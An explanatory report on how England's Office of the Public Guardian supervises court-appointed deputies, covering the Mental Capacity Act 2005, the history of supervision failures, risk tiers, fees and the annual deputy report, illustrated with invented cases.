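# How England's Office of the Public Guardian Supervises Court-Appointed Deputies

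## What is a deputy, and why does a government agency supervise one?

In England and Wales, a deputy is a person or body that the Court of Protection appoints to make decisions for an adult who cannot make them because of an illness or injury affecting the mind or brain. Lawyers call this adult P. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), an agency of the Ministry of Justice that is separate from the court, supervises deputies. Its head, the Public Guardian, has a legal duty to do this under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Most deputies look after money and property. The court can also appoint one for health and personal care, though the mental health charity Mind, in its guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, calls this relatively rare.

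### From application to order

Arthur Bell, an invented example, is 81, has Alzheimer's disease and lives alone in a house he owns in Derby, with £70,000 in savings. He never signed a power of attorney, a document in which a person chooses in advance who will make decisions for him. (The chosen person is called an attorney, but need not be a lawyer.) Arthur has stopped opening his post, and his care costs more than his pension brings in. His bank will not take instructions from his daughter Helen, because being his daughter gives her no authority over his account. So Helen applies to the Court of Protection. She sends a professional's assessment of her father's capacity, a list of what he owns and owes, and a declaration about her own circumstances. A judge, usually working from the papers alone, then decides whether Arthur lacks capacity to make the decisions at issue and, if he does, whether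 he needs a deputy.

Capacity in English law belongs to a particular decision at a particular time. Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act, Arthur lacks capacity for a matter if he cannot decide it for himself when the decision arises because of an impairment or disturbance, even a temporary one, of his mind or brain. His age or diagnosis alone cannot prove that he lacks capacity. He may be able to choose his meals and visitors but not to weigh up the sale of a house, and he may be able to make a decision on a good morning but not on a bad evening. The law also presumes that he has capacity, and under section 1 of the Act nobody may treat him as incapable merely because he chooses unwisely. For example, betting £20 on a horse every Saturday for forty years would not in itself show that he lacks capacity.

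Where Arthur does lack capacity, whoever decides for him must act in his best interests under section 4. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a summary for local residents, lists what the decision-maker should take into account: the person's past and present wishes and feelings, their beliefs and values, and the views of people close to them. If Arthur always said he wanted to die in his own bed, Helen does not have to follow that wish, but she cannot ignore it just because a care home would be simpler.

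Helen will also probably inherit whatever her father does not spend. There is nothing sinister in that, and it is true of a great many relatives who take on this job, but it does mean that every pound she saves on his care may one day be hers. The National Audit Office, in *Public Guardianship Office* (2005), used a working definition of financial abuse that covers this very temptation: alongside theft and fraud, it includes hoarding a vulnerable person's resources for future gain. (The National Audit Office examines public spending for Parliament.)

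### What the court hands over and what it keeps

If the court finds that Arthur lacks capacity, section 16 of the Act allows it either to make a decision for him by order or to appoint a deputy, such as Helen, to make decisions for him. The judge must bear in mind that a decision by the court is preferable to appointing a deputy, and that a deputy's powers should be as limited in scope and duration as is reasonably practicable. If Arthur only needed to sell a house, one order could authorise the sale, and there would be no deputy to supervise.

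Managing P's money involves a stream of small decisions about care bills, benefits, insurance and repairs such as a leaking roof, and nobody wants to take each one to a judge. A judge can settle where P should live in one hearing, but money needs attention every week. This is probably why money deputies are common, despite the statutory preference for court decisions, while welfare deputies are rare.

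The judge therefore makes Helen deputy for her father's property and affairs. She must be at least 18 and must consent. The order sets out what she may do, which might include running his accounts, paying for his care and, if the judge thinks it right, selling the house. Within those limits the law treats her as Arthur's agent. She can recover reasonable expenses from his money, but she can be paid for her time only if the court directs it.

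Section 20 lists things she may not do. She cannot make a decision for her father if she knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that he can make it himself, so she must still consider his capacity each time. She cannot make a will for him or put his property into a settlement, which is a kind of trust; the court keeps both powers. She also cannot override a decision that an attorney acting for Arthur has properly made. A welfare deputy cannot refuse life-sustaining treatment for P or ban a named person from seeing P. A deputy may restrain P only if the court has expressly authorised it, the deputy reasonably believes that P lacks capacity in the matter and that restraint is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint is in proportion to that harm.

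Helen is what the OPG calls a lay deputy, an unpaid relative or friend. *Court appointed deputies*, a guide from the Social Care Institute for Excellence, distinguishes lay deputies from professional deputies, such as solicitors and accountants who charge for the work, and from public authority deputies, which are councils or health bodies. If nobody suitable is willing, the court can appoint a professional from a list that the OPG keeps. Under the older system, deputies were called receivers and dealt only with money. In February 2005, according to the National Audit Office, relatives held 53 per cent of these appointments and professionals, a category that then included councils, held 35 per cent.

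### Who does what

An ordinary agent answers to the person who hired him, who can read the bank statements, question the agent and sack him. Arthur did not hire Helen and probably cannot do any of these things, so somebody has to do them for him. The Act splits this job between the court and the Public Guardian, mainly in sections 16, 19 and 58.

| Task | Court of Protection | Public Guardian, through the OPG |
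|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Chooses the deputy and sets the powers | Keeps the register of orders |
| Security against loss | Decides what the deputy must provide | Receives it |
| Reports | Decides whether and when the deputy must report | Collects and reviews them |
| Visits | Can have the OPG arrange visits for its own cases | Sends a visitor to P or to the deputy, and gets a report back |
| Complaints | Rules on cases that reach it | Takes complaints about deputies and investigates |
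| Removal | Ends the appointment or cuts back the powers | Applies to the court |

The last row matters most in practice. The Public Guardian cannot dismiss Helen, however bad the accounts look. Section 16 reserves that power to the court, which must first be satisfied that she has exceeded her authority or acted against her father's best interests, or is proposing to. The OPG therefore has to go to court as a party and prove its case. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 431 applications arising from its supervision and investigation work that year, with most of the litigation seeking to remove deputies or attorneys. This process is slower than a power of dismissal would be, but it gives the deputy a judge who did not run the investigation.

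The Lord Chancellor appoints the Public Guardian under section 57 of the Act, and the Public Guardian may authorise officers to carry out any of the role's functions. The duty therefore rests on one official, while some two thousand staff and agency workers do the work, much of which concerns powers of attorney. The deputy pays the supervision fees from P's money.

Section 58 of the Act lists "supervising deputies appointed by the court" among the Public Guardian's functions but does not define what supervision involves. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) indicate that ministers meant to put the administrative detail on security and reports into regulations. The 2007 regulations let the Public Guardian demand reports and information from deputies, but they don't specify how many reports staff should read closely or whom they should visit. The Office of the Public Guardian's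 *Fundamental Review of the Supervision of Court Appointed Deputies* (2014) states that no one prescribes the model of supervision and that the Public Guardian is responsible for designing it.

### Why attorneys escape routine supervision

If Arthur had signed a lasting power of attorney naming Helen as his attorney ten years ago, she could be paying the same bills from the same account today without annual reports or routine visits. The OPG would have registered the document and would investigate only if somebody complained.

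The justification for supervising deputies is that people under a deputyship, as the OPG noted in 2014, do not choose who acts for them, whereas Arthur would have chosen Helen as his attorney while he still had capacity. This is a reasonable argument about respecting P's wishes but a weaker one about risk. A man who chose well at 71 cannot be sure how his attorney will behave when he is 81, and by then he may be no better able to check than if a judge had made the appointment.

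The little evidence on the risk is old. In 2001 the OPG's predecessor commissioned a study of financial abuse from Salomons, a centre at Canterbury Christ Church University College. The researchers examined 48 files in which possible abuse had come to official attention. According to the National Audit Office's summary, the suspect was an attorney in 56 per cent of the files, a receiver in 12 per cent, and someone with no formal role in the rest. Attorneys outnumbered receivers among the suspects by nearly five to one, but there were only about three registered powers of attorney for every receivership at the end of 2004, so attorneys look somewhat over-represented. However, 12 per cent of 48 is only about six people, and the files cover only abuse that somebody noticed, so the study cannot show that supervision prevented any abuse.

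Oversight that relies on complaints also requires people to know where to complain. When the National Audit Office commissioned survey questions in July 2004, 12 per cent of respondents had heard of the agency then in charge, and around one per cent could describe its work reasonably accurately. In 2025 to 2026, however, the OPG received 13,183 concerns about attorneys, deputies and others, up 17 per cent from the previous year, and took on 3,645 of them for investigation.

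One case in the same annual report illustrates how far matters can go before the authorities notice. A council reported that attorneys were neglecting the care of P, the person who had appointed them, and giving away P's money. The attorneys would not produce accounts, so OPG investigators got the records from financial institutions and found that P was in debt. P had also suffered serious injuries, and the police became involved. The OPG applied to the court, which cancelled both powers of attorney and appointed a deputy. The OPG would collect the deputy's accounts every year, whereas it had investigated the attorneys because the council raised concerns.

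### How supervision moved out of the court's own office

The present split between judging and supervising is fairly recent. Before October 2007 the Court of Protection appointed receivers rather than deputies, and the body that checked on them was in effect the court's administrative office. In the 1990s this was the Public Trust Office, which became an executive agency of the Lord Chancellor's Department in July 1994. According to the Lord Chancellor's written answer in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, the office oversaw private receivers, managed money for people who had nobody else to do it, ran a banking service for funds in court, and acted as executor and trustee for various estates. It was therefore checking on receivers while its own chief executive was receiver for some 3,000 people.

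The office did the checking badly. The National Audit Office first reported on the subject in March 1994, in *Looking after the Financial Affairs of People with Mental Incapacity*. The auditors reported again in 1999 and restated those later findings in 2005. In 1996-97, 40 per cent of receivers sent in no annual account of what they had done with P's money. The office met five of its 22 customer service standards. It aimed to make yearly visits to everyone for whom its own chief executive was receiver, but visited only two-thirds of them. The Independent reported that most of the patients whose relatives had failed to file accounts had no insurance against fraud, and quoted the auditors' conclusion that there was "insufficient information to judge the possible level of undetected abuse".

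The Committee of Public Accounts, the group of MPs that follows up the auditors' work, was harsher when it reported in September 1999. It was "astonished" that the office had agreed a procedure with the court in 1995 for chasing overdue accounts and had still not put it into effect. Staff were also slow to review the accounts that did arrive. In 1997-98 they reviewed at most 30 per cent of private receivers' accounts within four weeks, against a target of 80 per cent. They had managed 85 per cent in 1992-93, so performance fell in the years after the first critical report. Patients in the north were six times as likely to get a visit as patients in London, and the office lacked the information to explain the difference.

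In March 1999 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, conceded the failure to chase and review accounts, but told the House of Lords that nobody was suggesting any patient had lost money as a result (Hansard, 1999). He announced ten extra posts for checking accounts and £500,000 a year for case management. His reassurance was compatible with the auditors' complaint, because an office that did not collect accounts would not find many losses in them.

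In November of that year the government published a review of the office. The minister's summary said that other public, voluntary and private organisations should take over the key services (Hansard, 1999). The Lord Chancellor broke up the office, moving its trust work to the Official Solicitor and its banking work to the Court Service. Meanwhile the Committee of Public Accounts produced a third critical report in seven years. Public Finance's *Why should boss of failing PTO get bonus, ask MPs* (2001) reports that the committee's chairman, David Davis, called the department's approach "clearly too hands-off". The bonus in the title was the maximum, £11,800, for the departing chief executive.

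In April 2001 the remaining work, overseeing receivers and registering powers of attorney, passed to a new Public Guardianship Office. By 2005 the National Audit Office reported improvement. In a sample of 108 cases, 92 per cent of accounts had arrived within six months of falling due, and visits had risen from about 1,700 in 1997-98 to 6,675 in 2003-04. The office had also reduced the number of cases in which its own chief executive was receiver to 244. Checking the accounts proved harder than collecting them. The auditors found one set whose bank statements showed 27 cash and cheque withdrawals, totalling £18,408, in four weeks of the summer of 2002, and the staff who reviewed that account had not asked about them. The office also did not compile what it knew about how abuse happened or how it was discovered, so it could not tell which of its checks were working.

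Throughout this period, the Public Guardianship Office remained the administrative arm of the Court of Protection and carried out its decisions. The scandal of the 1990s had led to a better-run office but had not changed its constitutional position. The Mental Capacity Act did, though its main purpose was to reform the law on deciding for other people. It replaced receivers with deputies, whose powers could extend to health and welfare. It also set up a new Court of Protection and made the Public Guardian a statutory office-holder with his own supervisory duty. The OPG opened in October 2007. The auditors had complained about late paperwork, too few visits and poor information, and a separate supervisor does not by itself fix any of those problems.

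### How many people are under supervision

There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, up 5.6 per cent from 61,038 a year earlier, according to the OPG. In 2013-14 it was supervising about 49,000 cases, according to its 2014 review.

The register of powers of attorney has 10,620,245 entries, roughly 165 for each deputyship. That ratio overstates how many attorneys are managing the life of someone who has lost capacity, because people have to register a lasting power before anyone can use it, many do so while well, and one person can make two, one for money and one for health. But even if only one registered power in fifty were in use for someone who had lost capacity, those powers would still outnumber deputyships by more than three to one.

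The annual report also gives a "supervision caseload" of 66,486, which the OPG describes as the number of individuals who have deputies. This should be lower than the number of deputyships, since different deputies can hold separate orders for the same person, yet it is higher by 2,030. The OPG also supervises guardians of missing people, but they account for seven cases at most. The OPG gives no explanation alongside the figures. The caseload may include files that stay open for a time after P has died, since the totals kept by the agency's predecessors included dead clients whose cases staff were still winding up. The apparent fall from about 39,000 receiverships in 1999-2000 to 29,318 in March 2004 came largely from removing closed cases from the count. The safer figure for the number of deputyships in force is 64,456.

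## How does the agency decide how closely to watch each deputy?

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves the method of supervision to the Public Guardian. Ministers came closest to prescribing one when they set the fees. *The Public Guardian (Fees, etc) Regulations 2007* (2007) listed three levels of supervision, set a fee for each and required the Public Guardian to choose a level for every deputy, but did not say how to choose.

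### The tiers of 2007

In July 2006 the Public Guardianship Office, which was about to become the OPG, commissioned the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to design the tests, and then adopted them. The OPG set out the reasoning in its 2014 review. Because the court could limit a deputy's powers wherever it saw a need, the designers inferred that the judge thought a deputy with wide powers was fairly safe, and that most such deputies would need little watching. That is a lot to infer from the decision of a judge who has usually seen only the papers. A wide order may also just mean that P has a lot to manage.

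The OPG assigned cases to supervision types mainly by how much money P had. If P had less than £16,000, the case went into Type 3, and the deputy did not have to send a yearly report. The OPG made contact about every three years, mainly to check whether P had become richer. Cases above £16,000 went into Type 2, where deputies reported every year and staff fully reviewed a sample of the reports. Cases with solicitors or councils as deputies generally went into Type 2 as well, because the designers assumed they were lower risk. Type 1 was for cases where a problem had already come up. Staff worked on these closely, and investigated if necessary, until the case could move back to lighter supervision.

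By 2008 the OPG had noticed that some deputies needed more than a random check but had done nothing to justify an investigation, so in April 2009 it added an intermediate level of supervision, Type 2A. The table shows the caseload in April 2012 and the fees that applied until October 2011.

| Level | Cases | Share | What staff did | Yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (close) | 317 | under 1% | Assigned a caseworker, investigated, visited, checked reports, went to court | £800 |
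| Type 2A (intermediate) | 8,553 | 20.4% | Contacted new lay deputies, visited, reviewed reports, reviewed the case yearly | £350 |
| Type 2 (light-touch) | 22,385 | 53.4% | Collected reports, checked a random 10%, made random visits to 10%, reviewed the case every three years | £175 |
| Type 3 (minimal) | 10,683 | 25.5% | Reviewed the case every three years, gave advice when asked | Nil |

Nearly four-fifths of cases were in the two lightest tiers of supervision. The OPG put the average length of an order at three and a half years, long enough for about three yearly reports. If staff checked a new sample of 10 per cent of Type 2 reports each year, a Type 2 deputy had a 73 per cent chance of filing three reports without having any of them checked. A Type 3 deputy might hear from the agency only once during the deputyship.

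### Charging P for the investigation

P paid these fees, which rose with the level of supervision. The Office of the Public Guardian (2011) admitted in a consultation paper that, at the highest level, when it investigated a deputy, it charged P to find out whether P was a victim of fraud or abuse.

The agency proposed a flat fee of £320 for everyone in the three upper tiers and £35 for Type 3. Part of the £320 would go towards the general cost of investigations. More than 7,500 people would pay less, but over 20,000 in Type 2 would pay £320 instead of £175. To justify the increase, the OPG promised that over three years each case would receive most or all of a list of measures, including a visit, a detailed review of a report and a formal telephone interview. That promise is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent sampling in the April 2012 table, which would reach at most 30 per cent of Type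 2 deputies in three years.

*The Public Guardian (Fees, etc.) (Amendment) Regulations 2011* (2011) brought in the new fees that October and named the two levels "general" and "minimal". So for a while, P was charged under two levels while OPG staff still sorted cases into four. Staff moved to two levels later, which is presumably why LAG's *Supervision*, a section of a legal handbook from the Legal Action Group, dates the change to 2015.

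### Why the OPG gave up on tiers

The number of supervised cases tripled from 15,935 in 2008-09 to 49,006 in 2013-14, and some MPs were unhappy about what professional deputies charged. In October 2012 the government announced a fundamental review, which the OPG carried out itself. Over the next six months it gathered, by its own count, 29,000 questionnaires, surveys and interviews. It held workshops with its staff, exchanged information with other supervisory bodies, and interviewed 60 lay, professional and council deputies at greater length. It also talked to a few of the people they acted for.

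Staff assigned each deputy to a supervision tier when the court appointed them. The Office of the Public Guardian concluded that this was a bad time to make its main decision, because staff might know very little about P's needs, the deputy's abilities or how demanding the job would be. The agency improved its assessment criteria over the years, but a deputy who started in a low tier and then began to struggle could go unnoticed because low tiers received little scrutiny. By the time of the three-yearly contact, some Type 3 deputies had moved house or died, and in other cases P had died.

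Moving a case between tiers also caused problems. A new team had to read the file from the beginning, deputies received contradictory advice, and staff sometimes lost sight of the original problem during the handover. Many of the deputies interviewed had not noticed any real difference in service when they moved up or down a tier, although before October 2011 the fee could double.

This is good evidence that the tiers were confusing and that deputies wanted more help, especially in the first few months. It is weaker evidence about how well clients were protected, because it comes from the people being supervised, and a dishonest deputy is unlikely to tell an interviewer that nobody reads his reports. The OPG did not estimate how many struggling deputies the tiers had missed, or how much money their clients had lost. In December 2014 it announced that the review had achieved its aims, although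 several of the main changes had yet to start.

### Teams, phone calls and traffic lights

The largest change was to organise staff by type of deputy instead of by tier. Between November 2013 and April 2014 the OPG set up separate teams for lay deputies, councils, professional and panel deputies, and health and welfare cases. One member of staff would deal with a problem from start to finish. This makes sense, because a daughter new to court orders and a solicitor with eighty clients make different mistakes, and you can't tell which kind of deputy you are dealing with from a bank balance of £16,000. In *Changes to OPG supervision levels* (2015), a note to clients from the law firm Wrigleys, a panel deputy thought the old tiers had "focused too much on risk and supervision of deputies, rather than providing support".

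The agency also moved its effort to the start of the deputyship. A case manager would call each new lay deputy, arrange a settling-in contact, consider a visit, and call again after six months to prepare for the first report. Eventually, every deputy would report each year, including those managing small estates. Staff would review the first report in full and later ones according to risk.

Case managers would reassess the risk each time they dealt with the deputy and decide what to do next. This would replace the single assessment at the outset. The OPG was less clear about how case managers would record the risk. In one passage of the review, red, amber and green ratings "will determine the extent of OPG's engagement". In another, the agency "may use" such a rating to time its next contact, and was still discussing whether to let outsiders see it.

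The OPG trained 75 front-line staff in the new way of working. If those 75 had carried the whole caseload of 2013-14, each would have had about 650 cases and roughly two and a half hours a year for each one. With so little time, continuous evaluation has to mean reassessing a deputy when something arrives, such as a report, a complaint or a phone call. A deputy who sends in tidy reports and never phones will therefore get little reassessment.

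### How many deputies are dishonest?

The OPG based the new model on a view of deputies that it borrowed from the Public Guardian for Scotland. On this view, about 80 per cent of people in any population want to do the right thing but may need support. About 18 per cent will do it if someone persuades them, or if they feel that others will notice when they don't. The remaining 2 to 3 per cent are "criminally intent" and need close monitoring.

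The figures were what the Scottish office had understood from discussions with its auditors, and the OPG cited no study of deputies to support them. The OPG compared them with research published in 2012 by HMRC, the tax authority. HMRC classed 53 per cent of its customers as willing and able to comply and 21 per cent as willing but needing help. Another 11 per cent were unaware of their obligations, though mostly low risk because their tax came out of their wages. A further 11 per cent were potential rule-breakers, and 4 per cent pushed or broke the rules.

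The OPG called the two sets of figures broadly consistent, and 74 per cent willing is not far from 80. But deputies differ from taxpayers in ways that could make them either more or less likely to comply. A deputy has volunteered, has made a declaration to a court and in many cases is looking after a parent, all of which suggests more honesty than average. However, a deputy also controls the money of someone who may never notice that it has gone, whereas an employee whose tax comes out of his wages has little opportunity to cheat. Nobody can tell from HMRC's figures which effect is stronger.

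The April 2012 caseload allows a rough check of the Scottish estimate. If 2 to 3 per cent of those 41,938 cases had a dishonest deputy, there were about 840 to 1,260 such cases. Type 1 contained only 317 cases, and some of those must have involved muddle rather than theft. So either the Scottish estimate was too high for deputies, or most of the dishonest ones were in the lighter tiers, where staff made random checks or none. The OPG's argument for change would have been much stronger if it had found out which.

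Supporting deputies first makes sense as long as dishonesty is rare, whatever the exact rate. Suppose 25 in every thousand deputies are dishonest, and a check of all the deputies' reports flags 20 of the 25 but also wrongly flags one in ten honest deputies. Staff would then have about 118 flagged deputies, 98 of them honest. A phone call asking for the missing receipts is a sensible first response, but it will not stop the 20 dishonest deputies, so somebody has to follow up if the receipts do not arrive.

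If the Scottish figures held for the 64,456 deputyships in force in March 2026, about 11,600 (18 per cent) would fall into the middle group, compared with some 1,300 to 1,900 in the criminally intent group. If that is even roughly right, much of the value of checking comes from deputies knowing that it happens. If an agency quietly cut back its checks, thefts might rise that year, but it would not find any more of them.

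### The rules now

Under the current rule in *Deputies*, the government's online guide, every new deputy has general supervision for the first year. After that, property and affairs deputies move to minimal supervision only if they manage less than £21,000 and also no longer need general supervision. Minimal supervision means a lower fee and a shorter yearly report. Welfare deputies stay under general supervision.

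The agency still emphasises early contact with lay deputies. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG Deputy Standards* (2023), new lay deputies each get a case manager and a settling-in call, and the agency aims to send a visitor to all of them within the first year.

In its account of supervision in 2025 to 2026, the Office of the Public Guardian says staff use the Deputy Standards, a list of what it expects of deputies, to assess risk and decide how much oversight each one needs. It does not mention the red, amber and green ratings. Case managers may still see colours on their screens, but there is no public sign that the ratings survived as a system, let alone the transparent one the agency had in mind in 2014. Staff are still supposed to reassess risk throughout the deputyship, which was the idea behind the ratings.

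Two deputies at the general level, whose clients each pay £320, can get very different amounts of scrutiny, and the difference grows when staff are short. In 2025 to 2026 the OPG fell behind with reviewing reports, partly because it gave priority to newly appointed lay deputies and the most vulnerable people. That priority seems right, but it means established deputies with clean records have to wait, and their records may be clean only because nobody has looked closely.

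### What it costs and who pays

The fees page of *Deputies* lists a one-off fee of £100 for assessing a new deputy, then a yearly fee of £320 for general supervision or £35 for minimal supervision. The yearly fee is due on 31 March for the year just ended, and the OPG charges only for the part of the year in which the deputy was acting. The deputy can pay from P's funds, or pay personally and claim the money back from P.

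People on certain means-tested benefits pay no fees. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Get help with paying OPG deputy fees* (2025) lists Housing Benefit, Income Support and the guarantee part of Pension Credit among these benefits. Universal Credit can also qualify. The exemption does not cover anyone with more than £16,000 in personal injury damages that the benefits office ignored when assessing them. People who are not exempt but have a gross income of £12,000 a year or less can have their fees halved, except the £35 fee. *The Public Guardian (Fees, etc) (Amendment) Regulations 2019* (2019) allow the OPG to waive or reduce the general fee for up to three years at a time, and give deputies six months from the date of an invoice to apply. A deputy can also write to ask for a reduction in cases of hardship.

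Eligibility for the half-price fee depends on income, not wealth. Someone with a small pension can qualify despite owning a valuable house, but a tenant with no savings and an income of £13,000 a year does not qualify unless he receives one of the listed benefits. The £12,000 income limit has been in use since at least 2011. A justice minister, Davies-Jones (2025), told Parliament in an October 2025 written answer, *Office of the Public Guardian*, that the agency was in the early stages of reviewing the limit and the other criteria.

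### Three cases

Helen Bell, the daughter from Derby, becomes deputy for her father Arthur on 1 October. Suppose his pensions come to £14,000 a year and he receives none of the listed benefits. He pays £100 for the assessment, £160 the following March for half a year of general supervision, and £320 each year after that. Three years later, care bills have reduced his £70,000 of savings to £15,000. Whether Helen can now move to minimal supervision may depend on the house, which Arthur still owns. The wording in the government's guide is only "managing less than £21,000", whereas LAG describes the test as one of total assets. If the OPG applies it that way, and the order covers the house, he will stay at the general level until he dies or the house is sold and the money spent.

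Doreen Pike lives in a rented flat, has £14,000 in savings and an income of £13,000, and gets no means-tested benefits. Her nephew Martin is her deputy. The first full year costs her £420, which is 3 per cent of her savings. If Martin does the job properly, she moves to minimal supervision and pays £35 a year. If he loses the receipts and ignores the OPG's letters, the agency can reasonably decide that he still needs general supervision, and Doreen will pay £285 a year more because her nephew is disorganised. The OPG set out to remove this kind of unfairness in 2011, but a small part of it remains.

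Callum Reid is 29 and has a brain injury from a road accident. A solicitor manages his £1.4 million in damages. The benefits office ignores the damages and pays him Universal Credit, which might otherwise exempt him from the fees, but an award of that size disqualifies him. Interest on the damages raises his income above £12,000, so he does not get the half-price rate either. He pays £320 a year, the same as Arthur, or about 0.02 per cent of his award. The OPG's team for professional deputies will probably look at his case along with the solicitor's many others.

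### Is £21,000 a good measure of risk?

One argument for an asset threshold is that a deputy has less to steal from a small estate. Another is that supervision fees reduce an estate that is already small. For someone with £10,000, three years of general supervision cost £960 and three years of minimal supervision cost £105, a difference of £855. Assuming that 3 per cent of deputies would steal everything, a rate taken from the top of the Scottish range, the average loss is £300 per estate. Even if general supervision prevented every theft and minimal supervision prevented none, people with £10,000 would as a group pay more for the extra protection than they got back. On the same assumptions, the extra fees would equal the losses prevented at £28,500, so a threshold of £21,000 is not unreasonable.

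The calculation overstates the value of general supervision by assuming that it always works, and understates it by counting the whole fee as the cost of watching one deputy, when part of it pays for investigations elsewhere. It also treats every pound as equal. If Martin takes £14,000 from Doreen, she has nothing left for a new cooker or a better care home, whereas Callum would lose only 1 per cent of his award if the solicitor took the same amount, and might never feel the loss. People buy insurance because they will pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin. But £855 is a high premium for covering £10,000, and Doreen and people like her have no say in whether to pay it.

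A more serious problem is that the asset line leaves out income, which a deputy also handles. The Office of the Public Guardian described it in 2011 as a threshold of capital. It therefore limits how much a deputy can steal at once, but not how much he can take over the life of the order. Over three years, £39,000 of Doreen's pensions will pass through Martin's hands, nearly three times her savings. If he kept part of each month's money and let the rent go unpaid, he could take more than £21,000 in that time, even though she never had that much at one time.

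The OPG also decided to raise the threshold from £16,000 to £21,000 over four years because inflation had eroded the old figure, and it expected about 5,550 cases to drop into the lowest level of supervision. Wrigleys was already quoting £21,000 in October 2015, and the figure has not changed since. As prices rise, people who are slightly poorer in real terms end up above the threshold each year. They pay £320, and their deputies have a longer report to fill in. Closer supervision may make some of them safer. The OPG could check this by comparing how often its investigations uncover abuse in small and large estates, which it did not do in the 2014 review.

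## What must a deputy report, and what can the agency learn from it?

Staff at the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) compare each deputy's yearly report with the Deputy Standards, which the OPG published in February 2023 and also uses on visits. The standards cover lay deputies, professionals and councils, but the OPG expects more technical knowledge from deputies who charge for their work.

### The Deputy Standards

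The standards fall into eight groups. The table gives examples from each.

| Group | Lay deputy | Professional deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Know enough law to do the job, report when asked, pay fees and bond premiums | Also keep up with case law, make sure the bond is large enough, carry indemnity insurance |
| Best interests | Consult people, involve P, keep records of conversations | Also arrange formal capacity assessments when appropriate |
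| Contact | Visit P at least once a year | Same, but justify more frequent visits |
| Managing money | Keep P's funds separate, claim benefits within three months, provide a personal allowance | Same, with no exception for long-standing joint accounts |
| Financial records | Keep receipts and records of significant decisions | Keep full records and have an accounting system |
| Property | Keep it secure and insured, sell only if the order allows | Same |
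| Health and welfare | Explain decisions about treatment and where P lives | Same |
| Additional duties | Tell the OPG about police investigations, lawsuits and worries about other deputies | Also audit case files and report investigations by a regulator |

The rule on separate funds bars Helen Bell from running her father's pension through her own account, though a husband who has shared an account with his wife for forty years can keep using it when he becomes her deputy. This is easier for ordinary families, but it makes their accounts harder to check, because nobody can tell how much of the shopping was for each spouse. A solicitor has to open an account in P's name. The Office of the Public Guardian (2026) reminded solicitors of this in January 2026 and warned that it would question large surpluses left in a firm's client account.

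The yearly visit is no extra work for Helen, because she sees her father anyway. A solicitor charges for the visit, which is presumably why professionals must justify going more often. A council only has to make sure that somebody visits.

The personal allowance is P's own spending money. According to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Guidance for Lay Deputies* (2023), someone in a care home should have enough for things like toiletries and chiropody. This standard matters most where the deputy stands to inherit. A daughter who never gives her father any spending money is in breach even if her accounts are in perfect order.

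The same guidance tells lay deputies to keep receipts and invoices for all transactions. The OPG's general guide, *SD3 How to be a property and affairs deputy*, is less strict. It tells deputies to keep them "where possible" and does not require a record of what P spends from a small allowance.

Professionals also face a stricter procedure for conflicts of interest. If a solicitor wants to give P's legal work to her own firm, the Office of the Public Guardian expects her to try to get three quotations. She normally needs the court's permission first if the work will cost more than £2,000 plus VAT. Helen only has to avoid conflicts and declare any personal interest that might cause one. She always has a large interest of this kind because she is probably her father's heir.

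### Decisions, people and contact

In March 2016, separate forms for money and for welfare replaced a single combined form, according to the law firm Banner Jones' *New Deputy Report Forms to Improve Safeguards for At-risk Adults*. Helen uses the full property form, OPG102. Its August 2018 edition, the Office of the Public Guardian's *Deputy report form* (2018), has 21 numbered pages before the extra sheets. The OPG updated its report forms in April 2026, according to the forms supplier OneAdvanced's *Form Updates for Laserform & Legal Forms* (2026), so the wording of some questions may have changed. Helen can also report online and enter transactions as she goes.

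After the names and dates, Helen lists the significant decisions she made during the year and how she involved her father, Arthur, in each. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG102A*, the guidance for this form, gives examples such as selling property, making gifts, paying for a different care home and going on frequent day trips. Buying food and toiletries doesn't count. If Arthur could take no part in a decision, Helen has to say so rather than leave the space blank. If she made no significant decisions that year, she has to explain that too.

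The deputy then gives the names and addresses of the people she consulted, and why she consulted them. The OPG wants to know that she consulted others and to have their contact details in case it has to investigate later.

The next questions are about Arthur's daily life. Helen says how often she visits or phones, and how often her father sees other people who would tell her if something was wrong. She also says who cares for him, who pays for it, when anyone last reviewed his care plan, and when she last checked his benefits. If somebody else receives income on his behalf, as care homes sometimes do, she reports that too.

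The OPG is inconsistent about visits. The standards require a deputy to visit at least once a year, yet the form includes a tick box for "less than once a year". Under the guidance, infrequent visits are not always a problem, provided someone independent would raise the alarm. A deputy who ticks the box may therefore not realise that they have admitted breaching a standard.

### A year of Arthur's money

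The accounts are the longest part of the form. Helen enters the year's total for each kind of income and spending, working from bank statements. She also has to give dates and descriptions for gifts, cash withdrawals, expenses, major purchases and transfers between accounts.

Suppose her first report covers Arthur's current account from 1 October to 30 September. The account held £3,000 at the start. His pensions brought in £14,000, and Helen moved £18,000 across from his savings to meet the care bills, making £32,000. She paid out:

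| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Care | £23,200 |
| Household bills, insurance and bond premium | £3,900 |
| Cash for food and taxis | £2,600 |
| House repairs, including £600 for the boiler | £1,400 |
| Arthur's personal allowance, £20 a week | £1,040 |
| OPG fees | £260 |
| Christmas presents for two grandchildren | £200 |
| **Total** | **£32,600** |

The opening balance plus income, minus spending, should equal the closing balance on the bank statement. Here £3,000 + £32,000 − £32,600 = £2,400, which matches the bank statement for 30 September.

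Suppose Helen had the boiler repaired but forgot to list the bill, or that she moved £600 to her own account and listed it as a boiler repair that never happened.

| | Correct report | Real repair left out | Invented repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Money in | £32,000 | £32,000 | £32,000 |
| Money out, as listed | £32,600 | £32,000 | £32,600 |
| Calculated closing balance | £2,400 | £3,000 | £2,400 |
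| Closing balance on statement | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Difference | £0 | £600 | £0 |

Unlike the theft, the honest mistake leaves a £600 gap in the accounts. Helen has to explain it, and a phone call would probably settle the matter. The OPG accepts that accounts sometimes fail to balance for good reasons, such as a cheque that has not cleared, but it may reject a report that doesn't explain the gap.

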